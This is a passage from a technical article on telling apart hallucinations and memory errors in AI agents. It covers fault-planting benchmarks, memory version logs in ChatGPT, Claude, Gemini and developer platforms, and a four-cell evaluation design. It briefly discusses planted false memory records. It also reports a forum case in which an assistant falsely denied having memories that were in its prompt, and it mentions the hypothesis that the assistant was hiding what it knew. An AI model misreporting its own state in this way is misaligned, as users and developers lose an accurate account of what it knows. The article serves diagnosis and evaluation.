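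Giving GPT-5.4 the source messages and a short description of how the memory system works raised the share of cases in which graph search found the exact operation from 44.2% to 58.3% (both figures exclude the long-context system). A developer investigating a real complaint may have neither the source messages nor the correct answer. Searching with the question alone found 59.5% of the source messages. Adding the correct answer to the search raised this to 70.3%, while adding the agent's wrong answer instead raised it to 62.2%, presumably because a wrong answer often mentions the right people and places.

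At these rates, an automatic diagnosis can suggest where an error arose but can't settle the question, and the researchers recommend human review. Many diagnoses taken together can still be useful. The researchers used the graph diagnoses to decide which of Mem0's three prompts to rewrite, and raised its score on LoCoMo from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the optimiser saw only the final answering step and had to rewrite all three prompts, the score fell to 44.7%. The comparison mostly shows the danger of rewriting prompts for steps the optimiser can't see.

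### Planting a fault to test the diagnosers

Human labels are expensive and, as the disagreements show, uncertain. An alternative is to cause the fault deliberately, so that its location is known. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) built the AgenticRAG-FP benchmark this way in *When Failures Propagate*. Its agents answer a question through a chain of searches, each depending on what the last one found.

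They started with runs that ended in a correct answer. At a chosen step, they removed the retrieved text, replaced it with something irrelevant, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent then continued from that point with its own searches and wrote a new answer. If the new answer was wrong, several diagnosers tried to identify the step with the planted fault. In other tests, they changed one fact in an otherwise relevant passage, which is closer to a bad memory record.

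The table shows the proportion of failures in which each method identified the correct step, with the number of failures in brackets. The left-hand results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the right-hand results combine it with GPT-4o-mini.

| Diagnoser | Text removed, replaced or added: step 1 (43) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) | One fact changed: step 1 (91) | Step 2 (51) | Step 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
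| Coverage score | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always blame step 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model as judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repair one step, keep the later ones | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | – |
| Repair one step, redo the later ones | – | – | – | 0.92 | 0.14 | – |

The coverage score's 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because of how the method works. It checks how much of the correct final answer appears in the text retrieved at each step, and marks the earliest step with too little as the source of the error. The first search in a chain seldom returns the final answer, even when nothing has gone wrong, so the method chose step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures on the left, wherever the fault was. It was right 39 times, while always choosing step 1 would have been right 43 times.

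The other methods found at most 48% of the faults at steps 2 and 3 on the left, compared with about a third for guessing among the three steps. The judge's 0.43 at step 3 also overstates how well it located faults, because it named step 3 in about a third of the failures at the other two steps as well. When only a single fact was changed, the judge's answers followed the fault more closely.

In one of those tests, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a truth commission jointly with another. Its second search should have identified the country as East Timor, but Pothuru and colleagues replaced that name with Chris Harrison. The agent finally replied that the president's name wasn't provided. The coverage score and one of the two repair methods placed the error at step 1, and the judge placed it at step 3. The other repair method correctly placed it at step 2.

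The repair methods try each step in turn, starting with the earliest. They rerun its search on clean documents and stop when the answer becomes correct. If the method keeps the later steps as they were, repairing the true cause may not help, because those steps already depend on the false fact. If it redoes the later steps, it can blame the wrong one for the opposite reason. Suppose the fault was at step 2. The method repairs step 1, which was fine, and then repeats step 2 with clean documents, which removes the fault by accident. The answer is now right, so step 1 gets the blame. This probably explains most of the fall from 0.92 to 0.14. (Neither method tried step 3 in the changed-fact tests because each had a limit of two attempts.)

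When Pothuru and colleagues changed a fact to a false one at step 1 or 2, the agent still answered correctly about 70% of the time, usually because it found better evidence in a later search. When they changed it at step 3, this fell to 27%. Finding an error in the record of a run therefore does not prove that the error caused the wrong answer. Searching the answer for the false value would also have missed two-thirds of the failures, since only 60 of the 177 wrong answers contained it.

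Applying these results to memory takes some care. The researchers changed the text the agent received but left the underlying documents clean, so another search could correct the mistake. A memory store with a false entry will keep returning it, so recovery would probably be rarer. The researchers also had no control in which the agent repeated the later steps without a planted fault. Since the models' answers vary by chance, some runs may have failed for other reasons, and in those the step counted as "right" isn't the cause. Every diagnoser in the table except the fixed rule also received the correct answer.

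### How the order of the tests decides the blame

A diagnosis that asks a fixed series of questions can give different results if the questions come in a different order, as Ha and colleagues' tracing of invented answers showed. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, use such a series to decide how to repair an agent's wrong answer:

1. Is the answer correct but worded differently from the reference answer? If so, it is a format error.
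2. Does the retrieved text contain enough to reach the correct answer? If so, the agent made a reasoning error, and the diagnosis names the earliest step where its reasoning went wrong.
3. If the text is insufficient, did the agent make at least one sensible search for the missing information? If so, it is a retriever error. If every search rested on an invented name or a false assumption, it is a search error.

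One agent had to say whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan was further south in China. The retrieved text placed Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the north-east, but the agent answered Kaiyuan. That text was enough to answer correctly, so this is a reasoning error.

The series works less well for a bad memory because no step checks whether the retrieved text is true. Suppose the store holds only the stale $1,200 budget for Lisbon. The agent makes a sensible search, receives that entry and answers $1,200. The error isn't a matter of wording, and the retrieved text doesn't contain the correct $1,500, so Doctor-RAG would record a retriever error, even though the retriever returned the only Lisbon budget in the store. The prescribed repair is to rephrase the search in at least three ways and try again, which can't find an entry that nobody saved. If the store had held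 both budgets, the search had returned both and the agent had still answered $1,200, Doctor-RAG would count the evidence as sufficient and attribute the error to the agent's reasoning, even though the stale entry is the same.

Checking the wording first can also hide a failed search. If the agent gives the right answer from its training but phrases it unusually, the case counts as a format error even if the search returned nothing useful.

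Jiao and colleagues give two rules for classifying a run with several errors, and the rules can conflict. They write that the earliest error decides the type, but their step-by-step procedure records a retriever error whenever any sensible search failed, even if a misguided search came before it. If an agent first searched for the wrong city and then searched properly without success, the two rules would give different labels.

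Small models learned to carry out the diagnosis from labels produced by a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus. They agreed with the larger model in 81.3% of 3,131 cases, but there were no human labels to show how often either was right. A program that always answered "retriever error" would have agreed with the larger model 52% of the time. Agreement was lowest for search errors, at 62.0%, and most of the confusion was between those and retriever errors.

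Jiao and colleagues also tested whether a different diagnosis would have led to a better repair. They repeated the repair on the 587 cases where the models disagreed, this time using the larger model's label. The share of answers repaired rose from 17.2% to 19.8%. (Elsewhere they give the repair rate as 10.5%, not 17.2%, for what seem to be the same cases with the original labels.) The gain was small partly because retriever and search errors receive similar repairs, which also makes a successful repair weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it.

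Pothuru and colleagues call their coverage score Doctor-RAG, but they tested a simplified version of that system's check for sufficient evidence, not these trained models. The zeros in their table therefore don't apply to the full system.

### Tracing a planted record

When someone has planted a record in the memory, every operation may still have worked as intended. If so, the run has no decisive fault to find, as *MemTrace* defines the term.

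An investigator can still follow the graph backward from the answer to the entries in the prompt, and from each entry to the message or document it came from. If they find a false source, they can follow the graph forward to every summary or lesson that drew on it. Deleting only the entry that led to the wrong answer would leave the other summaries and lessons in place.

A link in the graph shows that the reader model received an entry, but not that the entry changed the answer. To check whether it did, the investigator can remove the entry and ask the question again, as in the experiments with altered memories. If several entries repeat the claim, removing one may not change the answer. The investigator then has to remove them together, which is the same problem as finding a decisive set.

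The changed facts in Pothuru and colleagues' tests are the nearest measured equivalent, since each was a false statement in a passage that otherwise looked relevant. The judge identified the right search in 43% to 57% of the failures. A correct identification narrows the inquiry to one set of results, but the investigator still needs a trustworthy source to check those results against and find the false passage.

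Tracing also can't establish intent. A message that gives the Lisbon budget as $1,300 produces the same graph whether the user mistyped the figure or someone else deliberately put it in a document the agent read. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs to know who wrote the text and how it reached the agent.

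## What deployed systems record about their memories

Whether anyone can trace a wrong answer depends on what the product kept. Hendrickson, who proposed separating hallucination from memory corruption, had this problem with ChatGPT. He logged his workouts in it for a few weeks, including repetitions, weights and how each session felt, then asked it to compare that day's session with earlier ones. Its comparison was confident and detailed, but the sessions it cited didn't match what he had logged.

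He then reread his conversations. Some of the wrong details looked like a lossy summary of things he had typed weeks before, and others looked invented. ChatGPT might never have saved the real numbers, might have saved them and later lost them in a summary, or might have had them and made up others. The source records in his chat history showed that the answer was wrong, but he couldn't see what the memory had held on any given day or what the model had received with his question.

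This is a single undated report, online by late April 2026, by Hendrickson, who makes a memory product whose selling point is version history. He also goes beyond his evidence when he writes that every later comparison rested on the same drifted or missing data, because he couldn't establish that the memory was at fault.

### A case with the full prompt on file

*A grep told me where to look*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from August 2026, describes an assistant that its author built around a commercial language model. The software saves every call with the complete text the model received, including the retrieved memories, a record that Hendrickson lacked.

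On 22 August the author mentioned finishing a course on AI safety, and added "I don't know if you knew that". The assistant replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. The logged prompt for that reply contained the author's sentence about the course, written six days earlier, in a block of past messages labelled by speaker.

The store and the search had therefore both worked, and the reader model had hallucinated, since its prompt contradicted the claim to have no memory. The log doesn't show why. The author offers four explanations and can't choose between them:

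- The memories came at the end of a long prompt, and the model didn't use them.
- The model doesn't treat text that software has inserted into its prompt as its own remembering.
- Models produce "I have no memory of previous conversations" by default, and the author's closing remark invited it.
- The system had a reason to hide what it knew. The author calls this the least supported of the four.

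Moving the memories within the prompt might test the first explanation, and labelling them differently might test the second. The author hasn't found a way to do both and still tell the two effects apart.

A search for similar phrases in 88 calls with memories in the prompt found two matches, one a false alarm and the other a real denial of having any memory. There may have been more denials, because the search could have missed some that used other words. Even if it missed none, one case in 88 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%. The observed rate falls within the range that Yuan and colleagues found for answers contradicting retrieved entries, but their count didn't cover denials of having any memory.

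On the morning of the same day, a logging component that the author had written recorded a refusal that never happened. The same assistant treated the record as its own memory and added details to it. The false refusal was a memory-borne error, and the added details were hallucinations.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show their users

Most people who use an assistant have no such log. They depend on the controls that OpenAI describes in *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A dash means that the help page doesn't mention the feature.

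| | ChatGPT (late October 2026) | Claude (late November 2026) | Gemini (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entries | A summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories | A list of topics that the user can read and edit | A list of facts the user asked it to save |
| Automatic writing | Continually updates the summary | Saves and updates topics during chats | – |
| Earlier versions | For saved memories, on some plans and platforms | – | – |
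| Sources for an answer | Sometimes listed, not always completely | Links to past chats that Claude searched | A label that may be wrong |

*Dreaming* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a background process that reads past chats and updates the memory, because saved memories tend to go stale. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This would prevent many stale-memory errors, but the user only said they planned to go. If they cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the rewrite would replace a true record of the plan with a false claim that they went. An investigator would need the earlier version to trace the error, and OpenAI mentions version history only for saved memories.

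The list of sources can also be incomplete. In January 2026, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* quoted OpenAI's promise, in its release notes, that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source. By October, OpenAI was warning that the list may not show every factor behind a response. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* raises the concern that a partial list could conflict with a company's own logs. A source's absence from the list therefore doesn't prove that the model never received it. Google warns that Gemini may display source labels incorrectly, so a label in Gemini doesn't prove that the model used the memory.

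Users can also ask the assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests for ChatGPT. Google suggests asking Gemini for more information if it doesn't explain what it used. But the model generates these answers too, so they can be wrong. The forum author's assistant denied having memories that were in its prompt.

Claude's memory is now easier to inspect, but some entries are harder to check. Under the older system, which Anthropic still described in August 2026, Claude rebuilt a single summary every 24 hours, leaving out deleted conversations. Now Claude saves separate topics, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) points out that correcting a company's old name in one file fixes it in every later conversation. But the new entries remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, so the user no longer has the conversation to check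 them against. Anthropic doesn't log Enterprise members' edits to their memories, so an administrator can't use the audit log to find out whether a person changed an entry.

### What developers can see

Developers building their own agents get better records. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, as it stood in November 2026, every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter except by redaction. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* states that each version records the time, the kind of change, the content and whether the change came from a user, an API key, a service account or an agent's session. If it came from a session, the developer can look for the original message in the transcript. The event log also shows which memories the agent opened before it answered.

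In Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, as of November 2026, the revision for a model-generated memory keeps both the statement the model extracted and the text after merging with older content, which helps trace faults. If the extracted statement includes "excluding flights" and the merged text doesn't, the update step dropped the words. *MemTrace* distinguishes such update errors from extraction errors. Developers can label each revision with its source, but Google doesn't require it.

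Memory systems also need to prevent the model from guessing or altering source labels. Until June 2026, a model inferred all the metadata on long-term records in Amazon's AgentCore Memory, so a label meant to show where a fact came from could have been a guess. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced that applications can now attach metadata values that stay unchanged through extraction and consolidation.

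These histories expire, so the record of a rewrite in June may be gone by the time a user complains about it in September. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, but keeps the recent versions of an existing memory for longer. Google keeps them for 365 days by default, but for at most 48 hours after someone deletes the memory, and developers can turn the history off.

### The minimum record for a diagnosis

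Five pieces of information would be enough to tell a hallucination from a memory error in most cases. The table applies them to the September error, in which a June update dropped "excluding flights" from the Lisbon budget.

| Record | In the Lisbon case | What it helps determine |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The April and June messages | Whether the entry matches what the user wrote |
| Writer | The update model and its version | Whether a model, a person or other software made the change |
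| Time | April for the entry, June for the rewrite | Which value is newer, and which answers could have used it |
| Previous value | "$1,500, excluding flights" | Whether an update damaged a good entry |
| Exact text given to the model | The whole September prompt | Whether the reader model received the entry and misread it |

The investigator should start with a grounding check against the exact text. If the answer passes, the other four items help show whether the record was wrong and, if so, how the error arose. Knowing what wrote the record can be unexpectedly useful. In the forum case, knowing that a logging component had written the record of a refusal led directly to the fault.

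Each memory entry should record the date of its source as well as the date the entry was written. If a developer rebuilds the whole memory in June, every entry will have a June date, including the entry for a budget the user gave in March.

Hendrickson proposes auditing a memory by asking whether you can see what changed, reconstruct what the agent believed on a past date, and name the agent, session and input behind each fact. These questions cover the first four rows but not the fifth. A complete history of ChatGPT's memory would have shown him whether it held his real workout numbers. But if the numbers were there, he still couldn't have told whether the search had missed them or the model had failed to use them.

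Some agents discard their sources by design. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves "verified facts" and then clears the search results behind them from its context to make room. The agent decides what counts as verified, so a developer who wants to check its facts later has to log the search results elsewhere. Kwon's tests of compressed notes showed that keeping the source also helps the agent.

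### Overwriting and append-only storage

A database that overwrites keeps only the latest value. An append-only database never changes an old record, but adds a new one and works out the current value from the history. After the June update, the two would contain:

```
overwriting:   $1,500

append-only:   March   $1,200, excluding flights   user's message
               April   $1,500, excluding flights   user's message
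               June    $1,500                      update model
```

Hendrickson argues that every major kind of agent memory overwrites old values by default and keeps a history only if someone adds that feature. By November 2026 this was no longer true of Anthropic's and Google's developer platforms, which keep a current value for the agent and a log of earlier ones. He also presents unchangeable records as a way to prevent corruption, but this claims too much, because an agent that reads the newest line above would still subtract the flight from the budget. The history lets someone find the June rewrite and undo it.

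Old versions of memory entries take up little space compared with saved prompts. If a user has 100 entries of 200 bytes each and ten of them change every day, a year of old versions adds about 0.7 megabytes. If the user also sends 20 messages a day, each with a prompt of 20,000 bytes, saving the prompts for a year takes 146 megabytes, about 200 times as much. A developer can save space by recording which version of each entry went into a prompt instead of the prompt itself, but must then keep those versions to be able to reconstruct the prompt.

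Append-only storage also requires more computation, because the system has to work out the current value from a long history instead of reading one row. Systems can avoid most of this work by keeping a copy of the current value.

Privacy is the hardest problem to avoid, since a history kept for diagnosis also preserves what users want to erase. Anthropic's developer platform keeps old versions of a memory after someone deletes the memory. A developer can redact a version, which removes its content, file path and hash but keeps a record of when the change was made and which person or program made it. Redaction also removes the previous value that an investigator would need. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted ChatGPT saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

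### Copies that survive a correction

Correcting or deleting a source doesn't automatically change what the system made from it. A summary may still contain the old fact, and an embedding, the list of numbers used for similarity search, may still reflect the old text. A cache, which keeps recent results for quick reuse, may return the old entry until it expires. If the travel agent also wrote a summary of the user's summer plans that mentions $1,200, correcting only the Lisbon entry leaves two conflicting budgets in the store.

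Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much survives in summaries. (This is a different team from the one behind *HaluMem*.) They planted random codes in LongMemEval conversations, such as a "private session token" of XQ7-VIOLET-3829, and stored the conversations in several forms. They then deleted each code in various ways and tried to get the agent to reveal it. Their Forgetting Residue Score is calculated separately for the raw text and the summaries:

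```
residue = codes the agent still reveals after deletion / codes tested
```

They report the higher of the two scores. These are the results for 50 cases in which the system had summarised conversations as key facts:

| What the deletion changed | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The raw text only | 21% | 22% |
| The raw text and the summaries | 0% | 0% |

The agent revealed the codes about 20% of the time both before and after the raw text was deleted. The rate was low because the summaries had usually left the codes out. Deleting the raw text did essentially nothing to the copies that remained in the summaries. A real fact might survive more often, since a summary of key facts is more likely to keep an allergy than a random code.

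The zeros in the last row are probably optimistic as well. An exact-text search can find a unique code, but it can miss an allergy that a summary has reworded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect paraphrased facts. They also leave embeddings and caches to future work, so the study doesn't show how often copies stored there cause errors.

OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and then check the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If every derived entry listed its sources, software could find the entries based on that fact, including those that word it differently.

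### Drift rate and detectability

Hendrickson suggests testing a memory by storing known values, letting agents read and write for a week, and comparing the result with the originals. He proposes two scores:

```
drift rate    = values that changed without an explicit user correction / values stored
detectability = such changes for which the system can show the time, cause and old value
                / all such changes
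```

(He doesn't give formulas; these follow his descriptions, and the second could also count changes that users asked for.)

Suppose a tester stores 200 values and finds after a week that 30 have changed. Users had asked for 18 of those changes, so 12 were unrequested and the drift rate is 12/200, or 6%. If there is enough evidence to explain fully why nine of those 12 values changed, detectability is 9/12, or 75%.

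Drift isn't always an error. Changing "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore" counts as drift because the user never asked for it, but it is usually an improvement. A more serious problem is that the drift rate doesn't count failures to update. A store that ignored the April message and kept the $1,200 budget would have no drift, as would a store that nobody could update. The drift rate needs a second score for how many of the required changes the system made.

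Hendrickson wrote that he had started designing a benchmark called WRIT to measure these properties, but a web search in early December 2026 found no released version. Two other projects test some of them. *MELT* checks whether a memory handles later changes, for example by giving a user's new employer as current while retaining the old one. *Agent-Memory Integrity Leaderboard* (danchi17, July 2026) tested whether three systems could undo a correction when the user asks to go back without naming the old value. The system inspeximus, which keeps a version log, succeeded in 75% of 20 trials, and Mem0, which has no operation for this, succeeded in 20%. The results are self-published, and the small sample allows only a rough comparison.

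### AWS's advice on stored hallucinations

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, as it stood in June 2026, advises developers to catch invented facts before they enter memory. An automatic check compares the agent's output with reference text, and a second model reviews the important cases. AWS also recommends storing the results with each memory entry. AgentCore's own consolidation marks outdated memories as invalid but keeps them, so developers can trace the changes. If a check later finds a hallucination, AWS advises developers to flag everything that agent wrote during the session and warn any other agents that may have read it.

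This is a vendor's recommendation, built largely around its own products, and AWS gives no measurements of how well it works. Checking before writing makes sense for facts that the writer model invents, but it won't catch a user's typing mistake or a correction that never reached the system. Flagging a whole session will also hold back true entries until someone checks them. Sun and colleagues' tests of self-reports give some support to the advice not to rely on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

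### How common each cause is

AWS has also seen deployed agents act on stale memories. A post about AgentCore, which the HKU SPACE AI Hub republished as *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, describes a support agent that treated a billing dispute as active four months after it was resolved. Another agent gave outdated deployment advice from instructions that had since been replaced. These examples confirm that errors from memory occur outside benchmarks, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many answers the agents gave.

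The forum post does give a count of calls, but only for one unusual system and one kind of error. Its search worked because denials tend to use the same few phrases. An answer that repeats an old budget contains no such phrases, so the same method would miss almost every error that comes from the memory.

Complaints are also a poor sample of errors. People report the mistakes they notice, and they are more likely to notice an invented workout than a budget that was correct a month ago but is now out of date. People who publish a diagnosis tend to have unusually good logs or a memory product to promote. Even with millions of complaints, a company couldn't reliably separate hallucinations from errors that came from memory unless it had kept the prompts and the source records behind them.

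## How to build an evaluation that separates the two causes

A company that has kept its prompts and source records can test whether a better reader model or a better memory would prevent more of its errors. It needs to try each change separately and both together on the same questions, because the value of one may depend on the other.

### Two readers and two memories

The team starts with questions whose answers it can verify from users' messages. It runs the current system and saves the exact text that the search returns for each question. It then makes a reference memory for each question by correcting or removing wrong entries in a copy of the saved text and adding missing ones. The old reader and the new one each answer every question twice with the same instructions, once from the saved text and once from the reference memory.

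The saved text has to stay fixed because some agents write their own search queries. If it weren't fixed, a new reader would search differently and receive different entries, so the comparison would mix the effects of its searching and its reading. The team can separately test the new reader with its own searches afterwards.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) crosses models and memories in this way. It tested seven models on the same 350 pairs of cases under seven memory conditions and recorded 34,300 actions. The memory went straight into the prompt, so neither consolidation nor search could affect the result. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long tasks, builds each memory once and uses that fixed copy for every question, so an early answer can't change the memory used for a later one.

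Suppose a team tests 100 questions and gets these numbers of correct answers:

| | Actual memory | Reference memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Old reader** | 62 | 88 |
| **New reader** | 65 | 94 |

The gains are:

```
upgrade alone = 65 − 62     = 3
repair alone  = 88 − 62     = 26
both          = 94 − 62     = 32
interaction   = 32 − 3 − 26 = 3
```

The interaction is the difference between the joint gain and the sum of the two separate gains. In this example, the new reader answers 3 more questions correctly with the actual memory and 6 more with the repaired memory. A team that upgraded the reader first would therefore credit it with half the gain that a team that repaired the memory first would. Six answers are still wrong with the new reader and the repaired memory.

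Interactions can be much larger. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memories that store values calculated from other records, such as a list of "important contacts" based on how often the user meets people. When the user changes the definition of "important", the memory system has to detect that the list is out of date and then produce a new one. The study varied these two steps independently. Detecting the change raised accuracy by 14.4 to 28.5 percentage points more when an exact calculation produced the new value than when a language model did. The four models compared in this way (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b) got at most 25% of the changed values right, so detecting the change often led only to a new wrong answer.

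### Classifying each question

The four totals don't show which repair each question needs. For that, the team has to look at each question's results in all four cells. The 100 questions might divide like this:

| Old reader, actual memory | Old reader, reference memory | New reader, actual memory | New reader, reference memory | Questions | What would fix the old system's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
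| ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 22 | Repairing the memory |
| ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | Either change |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | The new reader |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 5 | Only both changes together |
| ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 5 | Neither change |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 59 | Nothing to fix |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 2 | Nothing to fix, but the new reader fails unless the memory is repaired |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 | Nothing to fix, but the new reader fails with either memory |

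The five errors that need both changes each have two faults, either of which would make the answer wrong on its own. The earlier example in which the reader garbled a stale Lisbon budget is of this kind. A team that tried one change at a time would see no improvement on these questions and might wrongly conclude that neither the memory nor the reader was at fault.

The four errors that either change would fix occurred only because both faults were present. For example, an old reader receives both the March and April budgets and uses the March one.

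These patterns show which repair works, but not whether the old reader hallucinated. A grounding check on its original answers can show whether it did. Suppose that, of the 22 errors that repairing the memory fixes, 17 repeated a wrong record and five made claims that the retrieved text didn't support, perhaps because the search had found nothing useful. The 17 are memory-borne errors, and the five are hallucinations that a better memory would have prevented.

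Average gains can hide all of this. Five questions needed both changes, but the interaction is 3 because it also adds the two questions that the new reader gets wrong only with the actual memory and subtracts the four that either change alone would fix (5 + 2 − 4 = 3). If the first four rows of the table contained 26, 0, 6 and 1 questions, the totals would still be 62, 88, 65 and 94, but only one error would need both changes.

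Xu and colleagues measured two memories that had similar scores but different faults. After users changed their definitions, one memory gave 7.5% of the affected values correctly and the other 6.7%. The first never detected the changes, while the second detected nearly all of them but its writer model then worked out the wrong values.

### Separating real differences from chance

Because both readers answer the same questions, the team should use a paired test, which counts only the questions where one reader is right and the other is wrong. With the actual memory, the new reader fixes six of the old reader's errors and makes three new ones. If the readers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time (p = 0.51 in the exact form of McNemar's test), so the team has no good evidence that the upgrade helps with its current memory. Repairing the memory for the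 old reader fixes 26 errors and causes none. If the repair made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in 100 million.

The interaction needs its own test. It is positive for seven questions and negative for four, and a split at least that uneven is also likely by chance (p = 0.55). More questions would help. With 500 questions and the same proportions of outcomes, the upgrade would fix 30 errors and cause 15 (p of about 0.04).

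These calculations treat the questions as independent, but one bad record can spoil several questions about the same user. Hu and Ramachandran had a similar problem because many of their scenarios came from the same templates. When they resampled whole families of scenarios instead of single ones, their confidence intervals became 1.1 to 2.2 times as wide. A team with several questions per user can similarly resample by user, keeping each user's questions together.

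Random variation in the answers also makes the classification less reliable. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of differing from its usual result. With one run per cell, only 66% of the questions would show their usual pattern in all four cells (0.9⁴). If the team runs each cell five times and takes the majority result, this rises to about 97%, but 100 questions then require 2,000 answers. The team should combine each question's five runs per cell before the significance test, because counting them as separate questions would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

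### Finding the fault within the memory

In the main comparison, the reference memory goes straight into the prompt, so the 26-point gain includes errors by the search as well as wrong records. A few more cells can separate them. These are invented scores for the old reader on the same 100 questions:

| What the old reader receives | Correct answers | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7 | Which questions the model can answer without its memory |
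| Actual store, usual search | 62 | The starting point |
| Actual store, relevant entries picked by hand | 69 | The search costs 7 points with the actual store (69 − 62) |
| Original messages in place of those entries | 84 | The writer's changes and omissions cost 15 points (84 − 69) |
| Reference store, usual search | 79 | Correcting the records gains 17 points (79 − 62) |
| Reference memory placed in the prompt | 88 | The search costs 9 points even when the records are right (88 − 79) |

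Of the 26 points, 17 therefore come from better records and 9 from bypassing the search. A team that only corrected its store would gain 17 points.

The no-memory cell shows which questions are poor tests of the memory and where the memory does harm. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer every LoCoMo question with and without memory, and classified the memory's effect on each question as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. Memory improved the answer on 79.0% of questions when the system stored raw conversation and re-ranked its search results, but on 46.2% when it stored extracted facts and searched by keyword.

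*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026; not the *Don't Lose the Thread* team) uses three similar cells to diagnose agents after 50 to 200 sessions. The first uses the agent's own memory and search. The second replaces the search with an ideal one over the same store, and the third replaces the store with passages from the original history. A gain in the second cell points to a problem with search, and a gain in the third points to a problem with how the memory was written. The paper attributes any remaining errors to the model reading the passages.

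*AMA-Bench* reports results for the same stages on BabyAI, a simulated grid world. It tests memory systems built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The scores below are the share of correct answers:

| System | Original passages | Memory built from those passages | Memory with the system's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Mem1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| A-Mem | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
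| MemoryBank | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

HippoRAG2 and MemoryBank have final scores only 0.05 apart but need different repairs. HippoRAG2 loses most of its accuracy during search, while MemoryBank loses nearly all of it when it writes the memory. Even with the original passages, the model fails more than half the questions, so neither repair would be enough.

The same benchmark compares the effects of model size and memory design. Scores rose by an average of 0.038 from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, but varied by up to 0.45 between memory systems. This favours the memory explanation, although the first figure is an average gain and the second is the gap between the best and worst systems. Each system also seems to have used the same model for writing and reading, so these results can't fill the four cells above.

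A team can also check the retrieved text directly, as long as it considers the records together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, describe a user who asks how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The search found the order, dated 5 February, but missed a message about its arrival on 10 February. The order was relevant, so a measure that requires only one of the needed records would count the search as a success. Li and colleagues instead give a language model the question, the correct answer and all the retrieved text, and ask it whether the text is sufficient.

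### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can make a good system appear to fail. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports 99 errors that affect the score among LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. The key gives one answer as "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty", with a picture captioned as a red sports car. The car's name appears only in the search phrase used to find the picture, and no memory system receives that phrase. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

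The audit isn't peer-reviewed, but *LazyMem* reports a similar rate, with wrong answer keys for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%). In *Mnemosyne* (2025), the memory system's developers also found inaccurate keys when they reviewed answers the judge had rejected, though they had an interest in finding them. There is less evidence about LongMemEval. Petrov and colleagues mention a few error reports on its GitHub page but give no rate.

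If answer keys were wrong as often as in LoCoMo, a set of 100 would have about six wrong keys, as many as the errors left in the best cell of the example. The team should therefore start by checking the five questions marked wrong in all four cells.

An error in the answer key can also be mistaken for an error in the memory if the team writes the reference memory from the key. Suppose the store correctly lists the Lisbon budget as $1,500, but the key lists $1,300. Both readers are marked wrong when they answer $1,500 from the actual memory, then marked right when they copy $1,300 from the reference memory. The 22 questions where repairing the memory seemed to help show the same pattern. The team should write the reference memory from the source records and compare it with the key only afterwards.

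Ideally, several people check every key against the sources before the test, without seeing any system's answers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), five people reviewed each label that a program had flagged as suspect, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. A team that can't check every key should include in its checks a random sample of the questions its system got right, because a wrong key can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct.

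### Errors by the judge

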